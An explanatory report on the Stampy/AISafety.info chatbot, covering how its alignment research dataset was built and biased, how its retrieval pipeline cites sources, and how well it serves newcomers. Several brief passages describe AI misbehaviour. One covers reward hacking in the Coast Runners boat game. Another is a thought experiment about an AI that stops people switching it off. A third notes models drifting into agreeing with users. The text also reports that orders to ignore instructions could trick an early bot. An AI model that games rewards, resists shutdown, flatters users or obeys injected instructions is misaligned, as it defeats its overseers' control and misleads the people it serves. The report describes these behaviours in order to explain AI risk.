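The chatbot searches the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of papers, posts, books and transcripts on AI alignment. A group of researchers assembled it in 2022 to study the field, before the chatbot existed, and Stampy's volunteers later took over its upkeep.

### The 2022 dataset

Alignment researchers publish in many places because they want to exchange ideas quickly. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues argued that this makes the field hard for young researchers to enter, so they collected and analysed the writing. They did this at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams carry out research projects.

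Version 1.0 of the dataset, dated 4 June 2022, contained posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and papers from arXiv, where scientists share papers without waiting for a journal. It also included transcripts of lectures and conversations, produced by speech-recognition software. In the notes released with the data, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the team asked for volunteers to clean the transcripts.

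In a forum post about the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the team called the collection its main output. The team hoped someone would use the collection to build a search service for alignment literature, and already had a prototype of one. Stampy's chatbot now fills roughly that role.

### Finding the papers the team had missed

The team chose its first arXiv papers by hand, starting with a bibliography from early 2020 and adding papers from other lists or on its own judgement. It was strict in order to limit irrelevant papers. When it counted papers by year, the number on arXiv seemed to have fallen recently, but the team suspected that it had missed newer papers.

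To check, it trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new items. The hand-picked papers were the examples of alignment research, and the papers they cited were the counterexamples. SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, turned each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then learned how much each number should count for or against a paper and combined the numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

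Papers cited by alignment papers are difficult counterexamples because they may share much of the same vocabulary. The classifier had to distinguish an alignment paper from, for example, a reinforcement learning paper it cites, which is harder than distinguishing alignment from physics. The team reported that the classifier performed well, including on papers from unrelated sources.

The team then scored every paper it could collect from arXiv's AI category and added those that scored above 75%. It chose that cutoff after looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming the papers. A higher cutoff would have let in fewer irrelevant papers but missed more relevant ones. Adding the new papers turned the apparent fall into a rapid rise.

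This is good evidence that the first list had missed recent work, but weaker evidence of how fast the field was growing. Researchers post more AI papers every year, so if a classifier wrongly accepts the same small fraction of them, its errors alone will make the count rise. The classifier's examples of alignment research also came largely from an older list, so it may have scored newer kinds of work too low.

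### What Stampy's volunteers changed

The developer Daniel O'Connell listed 28 sources in *add loader script*, an undated early change to the collection's files. According to the accompanying description, Stampy's volunteers kept the full text of an arXiv paper only if someone had labelled it by hand as alignment research. If only the classifier had picked a paper, they kept just its title and other details. The later public version of the collection has no field for the hand label or the classifier's score, so people who download it cannot tell which papers a person checked.

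The volunteers said they wanted quality over quantity. They dropped three blogs from O'Connell's list, including Wait But Why, which covers many subjects besides AI. But they added six, most of them closer to technical research, such as the ML Safety Newsletter and Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes work on the inner workings of language models. This raised the number of blogs from 14 to 17.

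The volunteers did most of the selection at the level of individual documents. They included posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum only if they had suitable tags. They added documents they had picked one by one and the recommended readings from the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. Anyone could suggest a source through a form. The volunteers also included the site's own answers and the videos on Rob Miles's channel.

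The rules were less strict for blogs than for forum posts, which need the right tag even if they are about AI. The volunteers explain on the description page for the public copy, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, that they scrape entire blogs, so an essay on any subject can get in if its author's blog is on the list. This saves a lot of work, and an essay on an unrelated subject does little harm unless someone asks the chatbot about it.

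### From a web page to the chatbot's index

When a researcher publishes a new post on the Alignment Forum, a program that regularly checks the chosen sources finds and downloads it. Each source needs its own code because websites, PDFs and videos hold their text in different forms.

Another program, the parser, extracts the article's text from the page. This is harder for papers than for posts. For arXiv papers, the 2022 team used a converter to turn LaTeX, a typesetting format common in mathematics, into plainer text. Videos have to be transcribed first, and any transcription errors go into the collection.

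The software then checks that the entry has seven required fields: an identifier, the source, the title, the authors, the full text, a link and the publication date. The description of O'Connell's early version required all of these except the authors and publication date, and programmers using the 2022 data had to write code that could handle missing fields. The check does not assess the article's quality. The chatbot cites what it finds, so readers need the link to check a passage.

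If the entry passes, the software stores the whole article in a MySQL database, so the developers can later cut articles up differently without downloading them again.

Next, the software cuts the article into chunks, short passages that the chatbot can find separately. The chunks have a fixed size, which is simple, but a cut can fall in the middle of an argument. If an author explains a view for three paragraphs before rejecting it, the explanation may end up in one chunk and the rejection in the next.

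Finally, the software creates an embedding for each chunk and loads it into an index on Pinecone, a commercial service that stores embeddings and finds the ones most similar to a given text. Each chunk stays linked to its article, so the chatbot can cite the source.

Authors also edit their posts after publishing them, and editors revise the site's own answers, so the software has to update old entries as well as add new ones. If an editor corrects a forecast on the timelines page, the chatbot may still find the old figure until the software fetches the page again and replaces its chunks.

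### The size and age of the public copy

The volunteers published a copy of the collection on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The description page lists 14,271 documents totaling about 472 MB, an average of 33 KB or roughly 5,500 words each. If each chunk were 300 words long (a figure made up for illustration), the collection would produce about 260,000 chunks.

An August 2024 copy of the file list for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* shows how much text came from each source. The percentages below are based on file sizes, which include details such as titles and links.

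| Source | Size (MB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 117 | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80.2 | 18% |
| Documents picked one by one | 69.8 | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56.4 | 13% |
| Blogs | 56 | 13% |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 28.7 | 7% |
| YouTube | 21.1 | 5% |
| Four smaller sources | 9.7 | 2% |
| AISafety.info's own answers | 0.9 | 0.2% |

In April 2025, Hugging Face still listed 16 November 2023 as the date of the last update. The count of 14,271 is probably older. According to the August 2024 list, the volunteers last edited the description page around August 2023 and uploaded most of the files around November 2023. The files add up to about 440 MB, while the description page gives a download size of 485 MB, so the volunteers seem to have removed or shortened some of the text between those dates.

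A contributor to the code confirmed in 2026 that the public copy was out of date, and said they had hesitated to update it for reasons that now seemed silly. A copy downloaded in October 2026 therefore contains almost nothing from the past three years. The chatbot uses a separate database that may be much newer, but no later figure for its size was found.

### Whose views the collection contains

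On the description page, the volunteers warn that posts from LessWrong "have overweighted content on doom and existential risk" and urge caution when training language models on the data. They give no figures and do not say what the right weight would be. LessWrong accounts for only 13% of the text, but the Alignment Forum shares many writers and posts with it, and the two sites and the Effective Altruism Forum together supply 38%. The blogs include those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded and which considers extinction likely. None of the 17 blogs is known mainly for scepticism about the risk.

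The warning is about training, in which a model picks up patterns from its training texts. The chatbot only looks up passages, so the bias affects some questions far more than others. If a visitor asks how researchers look inside a neural network, the closest matches will probably come from technical papers, and the amount of writing about doom elsewhere hardly matters. If the visitor asks whether AI could kill everyone, most of the closest matches will come from people who have written about it at length. People who think it far-fetched write less about it, and often in places the software does not collect from.

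Prolific authors also make up a larger share of the collection. In the 2022 data, six researchers had each written more than 60 articles, while most had written only a few. A chatbot that searches such a collection may find one person's opinion in several passages and present it as the view of several people.

The 2022 team pointed out that researchers may leave important topics undocumented because publishing could be dangerous, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. The collection's description page lists English as the only language. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on six scholarly databases, one of them Chinese. Because it relies on scholarly work, its method would miss most of the forum debate.

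The software does not collect comments on forum posts. If readers corrected a post's mistake in the comments, as they did with the team's own answer on timelines, the collection would include the mistake but not the correction. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post about what data future AI research assistants will need, suggests that comments could help teach an AI to judge and improve its own ideas. It also notes that finished articles show little of how researchers reached their conclusions, a gap that comments would only partly fill.

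### What a curator could do about the bias

Removing LessWrong would be a poor remedy, though the easiest one. The remaining forums and blogs contain many of the same arguments, and some of the technical work would be lost. When the 2022 team sorted articles into five groups by similarity, it found that most work on the theoretical foundations of alignment was on the Alignment Forum, which has close ties to LessWrong. Removing both would make the chatbot much worse at explaining ideas that its visitors come to ask about.

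A curator could instead keep only posts with high karma. This would remove many weak posts and take little work, because the data already includes karma scores. But critics see groupthink in karma voting, so the filter might make the imbalance worse.

Volunteers can't feasibly read everything. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,200 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, to read 14,271 documents of average length. Spending a minute and a half on the opening of each would take about nine weeks of full-time work. Even paid specialists who choose texts by hand miss some work. Arb Research, which compiled a review of alignment research with a grant from Coefficient Giving, said it had tried to include early and obscure work but had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

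Choosing papers by their citations takes less judgement but can miss relevant work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, started with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. The language model Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The post acknowledges that this method favoured papers close to the starting list and under-represented blog posts. A reader noticed that it had also missed articles from the journal Distill and two from Transformer Circuits Thread, which had almost no recorded citations. Stampy's collection includes both publications as sources.

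Adding sceptical writing would address the problem most directly. The new texts would have to deal with the same questions, because a thousand more papers on image recognition would lower the share of texts warning of doom without changing what the chatbot finds when someone asks about extinction. A few dozen well-argued articles by people who reject the case for extinction risk would help more. Someone would have to find them, get around paywalls or ask for permission, and write code for any unfamiliar format. The volunteers already pick some documents one by one, so they would not need a new system.

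The developers could also limit how many passages in one answer come from a single author or website. This would prevent one prolific writer from filling an answer, but would sometimes leave out the most relevant passage. The compulsory fields already record the authors and source. Copies of the same article on two sites would have to be handled separately. O'Connell's script removed entries with the same identifier, which does not help if each copy has its own.

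Adding sceptical articles and limiting passages per author would be the best combination for a small team, because it would take only a modest number of articles and the editors wouldn't have to remove writing that the chatbot needs.

### Who else has used the collection

The clearest reuse in 2026 is of the code. The Claude post's writer wanted to add forum posts and blogs to a database of nearly 4,000 papers but had not found a systematic way to collect them. In the comments, the person who works on Stampy's code recommended it, saying "I'd encourage you to steal from it", and said that collecting comments was a major piece of unfinished work. The writer later reported using the code as a starting point. The commenter also said they were the main bottleneck to updating the collection, but would not promise to return to it soon.

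There is less evidence that people have used the data itself. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the 2022 paper, but a citation does not show that anyone used the collection. No paper has turned up that reports training or testing a model on it, although people can download it without telling anyone.

The dataset's format may put some people off. Hugging Face usually lets visitors browse a dataset on its website, but it has disabled this for StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* because loading the data requires running the volunteers' own script. Someone who only wants one source can download its file directly. The volunteers chose the permissive MIT licence for the dataset, but they did not write most of the articles, so anyone planning to republish the texts should also check the original authors' terms.

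## How the chatbot turns a question into a cited answer

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages that a search has found. Researchers described the method in a May 2020 paper, and by early 2023 developers could get every part of it ready-made. In March 2023, a prize offered on LessWrong prompted several people to put the parts together for AI alignment, and Stampy's chatbot grew out of their work.

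### The LessWrong bounty

The LessWrong user ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot built by the end of the month. Many people, some of them influential, were hearing about existential risk from AI for the first time and making the same mistaken arguments, which ArthurB compared to the squares on a bingo card. The volunteers' April slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, quote the aim as "Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo."

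ArthurB thought a long FAQ would be the simplest remedy, but that a bot could do better. One reader disagreed and expected carefully curated information to remain much more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot. Stampy's volunteers were already writing an FAQ, and several people in the discussion urged entrants to work with them.

ArthurB also argued that entrants did not need fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it relevant passages with each question. ArthurB expected a retrieval bot to miss the point much more often than it contradicted the writers whose work it searched. Retrieval makes it easier to cite sources because the software has a record of the passages it supplied and can link to them, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps no record of which text a sentence came from. Developers can also add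 an article without further training.

The Stampy team had intended to use both fine-tuning and search. One member said in the discussion that the bot would probably use search and a model fine-tuned on the alignment literature, and perhaps on Stampy's own answers. The version the team released used search and an ordinary commercial model, and fine-tuning stayed on the list of ideas.

At least three bots appeared in the replies, including an early version of Stampy's chatbot. ArthurB gave the prize to another entrant, whose bot he called the best and only submission. The winner then offered to help the other teams.

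### From AlignmentSearch to the December 2023 prototype

Three students at McGill University built AlignmentSearch, the entry that mattered most for Stampy. It searched the 2022 version of the dataset in blocks of about 220 tokens (the units of text a model processes), or roughly 165 English words. Creating embeddings for the whole 1.2 GB collection cost about $50.

The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma to make the bot less likely to repeat foolish claims. They also attached the author and title to every block of text. A visitor could then ask what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks about interpretability and get passages he had written, even though writers rarely mention their own names.

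When the students answered questions about AlignmentSearch on LessWrong, they were already directing people to a newer version at Stampy's address. *AI Safety Chatbot*, AISafety.info's December 2023 announcement, credited AlignmentSearch as the basis of the team's own bot. Eight months after the first demonstration, the announcement still called the bot a very early prototype and warned that it might give inaccurate or inappropriate answers despite citing references.

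### One question, step by step

When a visitor types a question such as "Why can't we just switch a dangerous AI off?", the software first turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. According to the instructions for running the code behind the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, each embedding in the index has 1,536 numbers. The team used an OpenAI model to produce them in 2023, and the instructions now name another supplier, Voyage AI. Changing supplier means embedding the entire collection again, because the numbers in different models' embeddings don't correspond to each other.

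The index then compares the question with the stored chunks using the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The table shows the calculation with three numbers instead of 1,536. Its passages and numbers are invented.

| Text | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's question | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Passage A: an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
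| Passage B: someone could always pull the plug | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Passage C: how companies retire their old models | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Passage D: a history of chess computers | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The score for passage A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Every list in the table has a length of one (the squares of its numbers add up to one), so no passage scores higher just because its numbers are larger. If the numbers for passage D were twice as large, its score would double to 0.72 and it would rank above passage C without being any more relevant. To prevent this, embedding models usually return lists of length one.

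A high score means that a passage resembles the question, not that it is true or that its author believes it. Passage B would still come second if its author rejected the view it states in the next chunk, because it is about switching off an AI.

The software then takes the highest-scoring chunks. The announcement doesn't specify how many it takes or how long they are. If it took ten chunks the size of AlignmentSearch's, they would total 2,200 tokens, or about 1,650 words. Taking more chunks makes it more likely that they include the passage the visitor needs, but also brings in more chunks that only look relevant.

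Chunk size involves a similar compromise. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, tried splitting documents by paragraph for its own chatbot. The shorter chunks made citations easier to read, but the answers got worse because, without the surrounding text, the model was worse at choosing the right chunks and writing from them. A project that wants readers to check its sources could keep long chunks for the model and highlight the relevant sentence for the reader.

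Next, the software sends the model a prompt containing the retrieved passages, the question, and instructions on how to structure the answer and format the citations. According to the April slides, the volunteers wanted an accurate answer with sources for further study, little jargon, and language at the visitor's level.

The model writes the answer and marks which passage each part came from. The software can link each mark to the correct article because every passage is attached to the article it came from. But the model alone determines which sentence gets which mark, so a working link can still lead to an article that doesn't support the sentence.

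As the answer appears, the software adds one-sentence pop-up definitions, written by people, like those in the site's articles. These give newcomers a reliable explanation within the machine-written answer, as long as the model used the term in its usual sense.

Finally, the prototype suggested follow-up questions that the site's editors had already answered. The editors' answers had a darker background so that visitors could tell them from generated ones.

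### Conversations and changes of model

If the visitor replies "But would it know we were planning to?", a search for those words alone would find little of use because they don't mention switching anything off. AlignmentSearch handled this by sending the model the visitor's last four questions and the model's latest answer. The students could not include more because the retrieved passages took up so much of the model's input limit. The April slides mention another method, in which software rewrites the follow-up as a complete question before searching.

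By mid-2024 the software was also adding a summary of the conversation to the prompt. In *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a reviewer who watched all the chatbot's screen recordings from early June to early August 2024 found that this summary mistakenly included the visitor's newest question. Many replies then began "Based on the sources provided" when the software had provided none. The reviewer attributed nearly all the odd behaviour in the recordings to this fault and had worked out a fix.

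The model also changed, from OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-3.5-turbo at launch to Anthropic's Claude by July 2024. Developers can replace the model and keep the same collection and index, so two people who asked the same question a year apart may have received answers of quite different quality from the same sources.

Replacing the model also affected how easily visitors could make the bot misbehave. The McGill students admitted that anything subtler than a direct order to ignore its instructions could trick AlignmentSearch into producing nonsense. In the 2024 recordings, the reviewer saw several casual attempts fail and credited Claude, which suggests that Stampy's own software added little protection.

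### Three levels of difficulty

The prototype let visitors choose between three levels of complexity. According to AISafety.info, all three used the same chunks, and only the instructions in the prompt changed. For example, the model might receive the same page of a technical paper at the simplest level as at the hardest, but be told to explain it in plainer words.

This takes little work to build, since the developers need only three sets of instructions and one index. It also means that a beginner and an engineer who ask the same question get answers from the same sources, so the chatbot doesn't steer either of them towards a softer version of the argument.

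However, the search ignores the level the visitor picks. If the closest passages assume knowledge of how models are trained, the model has to add the missing explanation from its own training. These added sentences have no source, and they are the ones a beginner is least able to judge. The citations also lead the beginner to technical papers. Developers could avoid this by making the search favour introductory texts when a visitor picks the simplest level. This would be fairly easy because the collection records each text's source.

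AISafety.info's later help page on the chatbot does not mention the levels, so the team may have dropped them.

### Generated answers and written ones

In the prototype, the language model always wrote the first answer, even when the editors had already written one. The editors' answers could appear only as suggested follow-ups. This let the bot respond to the visitor's exact wording and level and draw on the whole collection, but it also meant that the model answered the most common questions, which the editors had worked on most.

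In a recording from 25 June 2024, a visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The site had a written answer, but the model generated a new one because the visitor had typed the question instead of clicking on it. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to written ones by meaning.

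The team later did something similar, and the bot now gives priority to a matching written answer, according to AISafety.info's help page. The page is undated, but the change had probably happened by October 2025, when Samin (2025) remarked that Stampy's chatbot was good at returning human-written answers. The remark appears in the comments on *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, which announced a competing chatbot meant to convince people of the danger from AI.

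Everyone who asks a common question now gets the same text, so the model can't make anything up, but the software can still match a question to the wrong answer. "How could AI kill everyone?" and "Will AI kill everyone?" have almost the same words and probably similar embeddings, but someone who asks the second wants to know how likely it is, and a list of scenarios would not help. Developers have to choose how similar two questions must be before the software treats them as the same. A strict threshold reduces these mismatches but sends many ordinary questions to the model.

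Written answers can also be incomplete. On 30 June 2024, a visitor clicked on a question about whether to expect "warning shots", meaning smaller AI disasters before an unrecoverable one. The written answer was one line long, and the reviewer suspected that part of it was missing.

A written answer is also the same for every visitor, whatever they said earlier in the conversation. The newer arrangement is still better for definitions and standard objections, where the site has good text and newcomers are unlikely to notice a mistake in a generated answer. For a question about the latest forecasts, a generated answer from recent sources could be better than a written one that no editor has updated for a year. The site could offer both by showing the written answer with a button that generates a reply to the visitor's own wording.

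### How errors arise and how to spot them

A hallucination is a statement that a language model makes up or that its cited source does not support. The team saw links to the original sources as one way to limit hallucinations, and said it was also working on the prompt and the quality of the collection. Links let a careful reader catch errors but do not prevent them.

Sometimes the search finds the wrong passages. The answer may then be accurate about a neighbouring subject, or so general that it would fit almost any question. Readers can usually tell from the titles of the sources. Rephrasing the question in the terms researchers use is often the quickest remedy. In one of the 2024 recordings, a visitor in Iowa asked whether anyone had considered maximising "non-zero sum-ness" as a principle for alignment, and had to rephrase the question a few times before the bot gave a relevant answer.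 In non-zero-sum situations everyone can gain at once, so a search for "cooperation" might have worked sooner.

The model can also misread the right passage. In the invented example, passage B describes a view that its author rejects. If the answer states that someone could always pull the plug, a reader who follows the link will find those words in the article, and the mistake only becomes clear in the next paragraph. It therefore helps to read a little before and after the cited passage, especially when a writer seems to be arguing against their own side.

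A plausible sentence whose citation doesn't support it is harder to spot. The model may take a claim from its training and attach the closest available source, or it may turn an author's "might" into "will". Because the cited article is on the right subject, a reader who only glances at it may miss the problem. Checking the citation means finding the claim itself in the article, stated with the same degree of certainty. Numbers and sentences that begin "researchers agree" need the most care.

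Developers can prevent part of this. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* recommends the company's built-in citation feature over instructions in the prompt, which is what Stampy's prototype relied on, and promises that every citation the feature returns will be valid. A valid citation points to text that was supplied to the model, but a person still has to judge whether that text supports the sentence. As another safeguard, Anthropic's sample prompt tells the model to find the most relevant quotations before it answers. Showing readers those quotations would spare them a search through a long paper.

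Outdated sources are harder to notice because they often fully support the sentence that cites them. A 2021 post about what language models cannot do may support the chatbot's sentence word for word, but the sentence may still be false in 2026. Readers can guard against this by checking the date of any source on current abilities, company policies or forecasts. If the author has since updated the article, they can see the problem by following the link.

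Some faults come from the surrounding software. In July 2024 a visitor asked what was behind the chatbot. The model replied that it ran on Claude, then made up another question about the risks of chatbots and added references. The reviewer also found reference lists in which every author's name appeared twice. Most such faults are strange enough for readers to notice. An answer that refers to sources but has no links is less obvious, and readers should treat it as the model's unsupported opinion.

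Visitors can report a bad answer through a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, which requires the question, the generated answer and the list of citations. A developer can use these to check whether the cited articles support the answer. The form does not collect the passages that the software retrieved but the model left out, so the developer would have to run the question again to find out whether the search missed a better passage.

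### What anyone has measured

The McGill students made the only direct comparison with ordinary chatbots from that period. They reported a "massive boost" in quality over ChatGPT without a special prompt, and results as good as or better than GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, both much stronger at the time. This was their impression, and they published no list of questions or scores.

Another LessWrong user soon tested the bot on basic questions. When asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned superintelligent machines turning humans into paper clips, said some people find the problem too vague, and then defined technical safety research. The students agreed the bot sometimes had trouble with basic questions but said they saw fewer such errors when it searched the full dataset. Their claim is therefore weak evidence even for March 2023, and it is no evidence about the models people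 use in 2026.

No measured rate of citation errors has turned up for Stampy's chatbot. The team logged conversations but said at launch that it had no automatic way to pick out feedback in them. It planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and use the votes to compare prompts. Reports through the form cannot give an error rate, because people have no reason to report good answers.

A small team could measure the citation error rate by hand. Suppose volunteers check 50 generated answers with four citations each and find that 20 of the 200 citations do not support their sentences. The error rate in the sample is 10%, and the true rate probably lies between about 6% and 14%. The range would be somewhat wider in practice, because one bad search can make all four citations in an answer wrong. At three minutes per citation, the work would take ten hours.

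The volunteers would also need to count the factual sentences that have no citation, since a bot could reach a low error rate by citing almost nothing. They should take the questions from the logs, because questions the team makes up are likely to share the collection's vocabulary and so make the search look better than it is.

### The improved chatbot for MIRI

In its donation appeal on Every.org, Stampy's AI Safety Info lists an improved chatbot "that MIRI [the Machine Intelligence Research Institute] is happy with" among the work the project was committed to finishing. It does not explain there what MIRI had asked for or whether MIRI was paying. No announcement that the work was finished has been found.

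With more money, the team also wanted to make the bot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", meaning a tool that helps people form accurate beliefs. The word "actually" suggests the team did not think the existing bot did this.

The most recent description of the bot's progress comes from the comments on Samin's announcement in October 2025. Samin thought Stampy's bot did not handle very unusual questions well. A Stampy contributor answered that it had improved a lot at these and that a test version was better still, but that its answers were too dense for the average person. The contributor also said the team had not managed to make the bot curious about what visitors believe, and that language models pushed in that direction tend to start agreeing with whatever visitors say.

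Samin had shared the details of his bot's design with the Stampy team but considered the design a poor match for them. His bot asks visitors for their age and profession and tries to find the argument that will persuade them, while Stampy's has to link to sources. Stampy's bot therefore has little to offer on an objection its collection doesn't cover, which a bot free to argue without sources could still answer.

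The test version may be the chatbot meant for MIRI, but no public source connects the two. MIRI's staff would be well qualified to judge whether the bot explains their arguments correctly. But they hold one of the most pessimistic positions in the field, so if their approval were the main test, the team would also need someone with a different view to check how the bot presents opposing arguments.

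## Judging how well it serves newcomers

The site serves newcomers well if they can find their question, understand the answer, check it and see what to do next. Very little public evidence measures any of this directly. The team gave two visitor counts in 2023, and most other evidence is forum readers' comments and the pages themselves.

### How many people visit

In 2023, before the soft launch, a forum reader asked how many people visited the site each month and how many of them ended up wanting to get involved. One team member replied that the project had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its web addresses. Another called traffic "pretty low", and neither said how many visitors wanted to get involved.

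The other figure comes from Steven Kaas, the lead editor, who told Manifund readers that the site had received 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, not counting the soft launch that was just beginning. Kaas thought the figure was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, because the team had been working on the front page and the articles and had promoted the site only through a few link posts.

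Analytics software usually counts unique visitors by browser or device, so someone who opens the site on a phone and a laptop counts twice. The 20,000 figure covers several addresses, and Kaas did not specify which ones his covered, so the two numbers don't show that readership fell. Some of the visitors may also have been bots, and the team did not mention whether its counts excluded them. According to Dark Visitors' *Global Bot & LLM Traffic*, bots account for 39% of visits to the websites that use the company's tracking service, but the company sells tools for monitoring bots and so benefits from drawing attention to them.

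No later figure for AISafety.info has turned up. Similarweb (2025) estimates that AISafety.com, a partner site with a similar name, had 38,800 visits in October 2025. One person can make many visits, so this figure also isn't a count of people. When AISafety.info asked for feedback on its two newer introductions, it forecast that they would get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, helped by a video from Rob Miles.

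Even in an accurate visitor count, someone who leaves after five seconds counts the same as someone who reads thirty answers. The count also doesn't distinguish newcomers from forum regulars, and links posted on forums probably attract more regulars than newcomers. It excludes people who read the site's explanations elsewhere, such as in a forum copy or in a reply from an AI assistant that has searched the web.

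Time spent on the site and return visits would be more informative. A Manifund commenter asked Kaas how long visitors spent on the site on average, what kinds of people used it, and how it helped them. The only figure he gave was the visitor count. As for the users, he suggested that the site might suit people who prefer text to video, and that it could cover more topics and link to more resources than Miles's channel.

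### What visitors have told the team

Before the public launch, the team used a feedback form to ask visitors about their previous experience with AI safety, how easy the site was to navigate, whether the search had helped and whether they would recommend the site. No published results have been found from this form or the survey on the 2026 homepage.

The form asked people to rate the answers from "Not very helpful" to "Very informative!". These ratings can show that a page is boring or hard to use, but people can find an explanation informative and still misunderstand it. To measure understanding, the team would have to ask visitors questions about the content, preferably before and after they read it.

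A suitable test may not exist yet. In March 2026, AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* still listed a proposed test of people's understanding of AI risks as "Seeking owner". The test was to have three versions, taking 30 seconds, 3 to 10 minutes and up to half an hour. The shortest could go at the end of an article for half the visitors and at the start for the other half. The difference between the two groups' scores would show roughly what the article had taught them.

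### Finding an answer

The most detailed complaint at the soft launch was about navigation. A LessWrong reader liked the content but found the interface "very counterintuitive". Closing an answer did not remove the related questions that had opened with it, so the page became more cluttered with every click. The reader could reset the page only by editing the web address and reloading, or by clicking the logo. The reader also could not tell which question had led to which, and could imagine giving up on reading everything about a subtopic because of these problems.

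One reader suggested different colours for different kinds of question and more levels of indentation. The team agreed that the page was confusing and said it already planned to change how questions opened and closed, but had not settled the details. Another reader asked for the page to scroll to show the whole of a newly opened answer, and a team member replied that he now kept noticing the problem.

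The design suited someone with a single question better than someone who wanted to work through a subject in order. A reader with no role in the project wrote a forum post, *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*. They were impressed by how much the team had written but thought the interface was "optimized for beginners", so they grouped the questions by subtopic in a single list, which the site also hosts. People who know what they are looking for can scan the list, but beginners may not recognise the terms.

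The 2026 homepage gives newcomers a clear sequence to follow, and visitors with a particular question can ask the chatbot. Whether they find the right answer depends on how well the bot interprets their wording.

The team could measure how well the site serves newcomers from the site's records. In the 2023 design, the share of searches that ended with a click on "I'm asking something else" would be a rough failure rate. It would miss people who gave up without clicking and those who settled for an answer to a slightly different question. No such figure has been found.

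### Understanding the answer

The reader who asked "Capable of what?" about the site's opening text in 2023 had two other objections. The text didn't explain how AI would reach the superhuman skill it predicted, and it then moved to goals that don't "line up with human values", at which point the reader expected newcomers to AI to give up. The reader said none of this would matter if the site was meant for people who already knew the basics, but the team replied that it was meant for everyone.

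A later version of the introduction, in use by April 2025, partly fixes this. It explains that current systems can "compose human-like text, play Go, write code, and model protein folding", and it defines the alignment problem in one sentence. It states that AI may soon overtake people but still does not explain how, so a newcomer has to open another article for an explanation.

In January 2025 the team said it had heard from people that most writing on AI safety was "too technical or specific" (melissasamworth, 2025, *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*). It planned to put the video on the homepage as an overview, and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, including those who worked on other causes, for feedback on the script. Forum readers who don't follow AI are closer to newcomers than alignment researchers are, but they already have an interest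 in large risks and some practice at reading arguments about them.

The newer introductory article, *A case for AI safety*, uses examples that need no technical background. In one, researchers trained an AI to score highly in Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. They expected it to learn to win races, but it circled in a loop collecting power-ups because that scored more points. The example clearly shows how a system can do what its training rewarded and still not do what its makers wanted.

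AISafety.info gives less support for its next step, the argument that almost any goal leads a superintelligent system to seek control and resources. The article uses a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make sure its owner never runs out of coffee. The AI buys supplies, then takes over transport and farmland, and finally stops people from switching it off. The team acknowledges that this example is contrived, but a newcomer could easily remember this story and the earlier one as the same kind of evidence.

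### Checking it and deciding what to do next

Most articles link to outside sources, so visitors can check them, but nobody has published how many visitors do. Dark Visitors reports that people click on about 2% of the links in answers from AI chat and search services. If Stampy's visitors behave similarly, the chatbot's warning to verify its sources won't protect many of them. They may click more often, though, because someone who visits a site about AI risk may be more curious than someone who asks a general assistant a passing question.

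The site gives plenty of advice on what to do next, mostly for people who want to join the field. AISafety.info's *What are some simple things I can do to contribute* recommends an online course, the book *The Alignment Problem*, local groups, Miles's Discord server and conferences. It warns that places on the courses can be competitive, though anyone can study the material alone. A separate set of articles, on how to help, branches according to the reader's situation. AISafety.info created it partly because existing advice services, such as 80,000 Hours, were getting more requests than they could handle.

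People who only want to know whether to worry, or what to ask a politician, probably far outnumber those looking for a career, but they have less use for a course or a conference. A short page for them could list two or three books or articles with conflicting views and explain how to follow the subject without joining anything.

The only record of someone getting involved is a testimonial from a volunteer, Mateusz Bagiński, who says he joined the AISafety.info team in September 2022 because he had some software engineering skills and wanted to reduce existential risk from AI. He seems to have been convinced of the risk before he joined, so his account is evidence that the project gave a motivated person something to do, but not that its answers persuaded him.

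### Whether the site presents one view as settled

A common criticism of introductions to AI risk is that they are really arguments for taking it seriously. For example, a commenter on Nicky Case's beginner's guide *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* objected to its flashcards because readers who are still deciding whether the problem is real have no reason to memorise its vocabulary. AISafety.info also mixes explanation with persuasion. A visitor who looks up "corrigibility" gets a definition written on the assumption that the concept matters.

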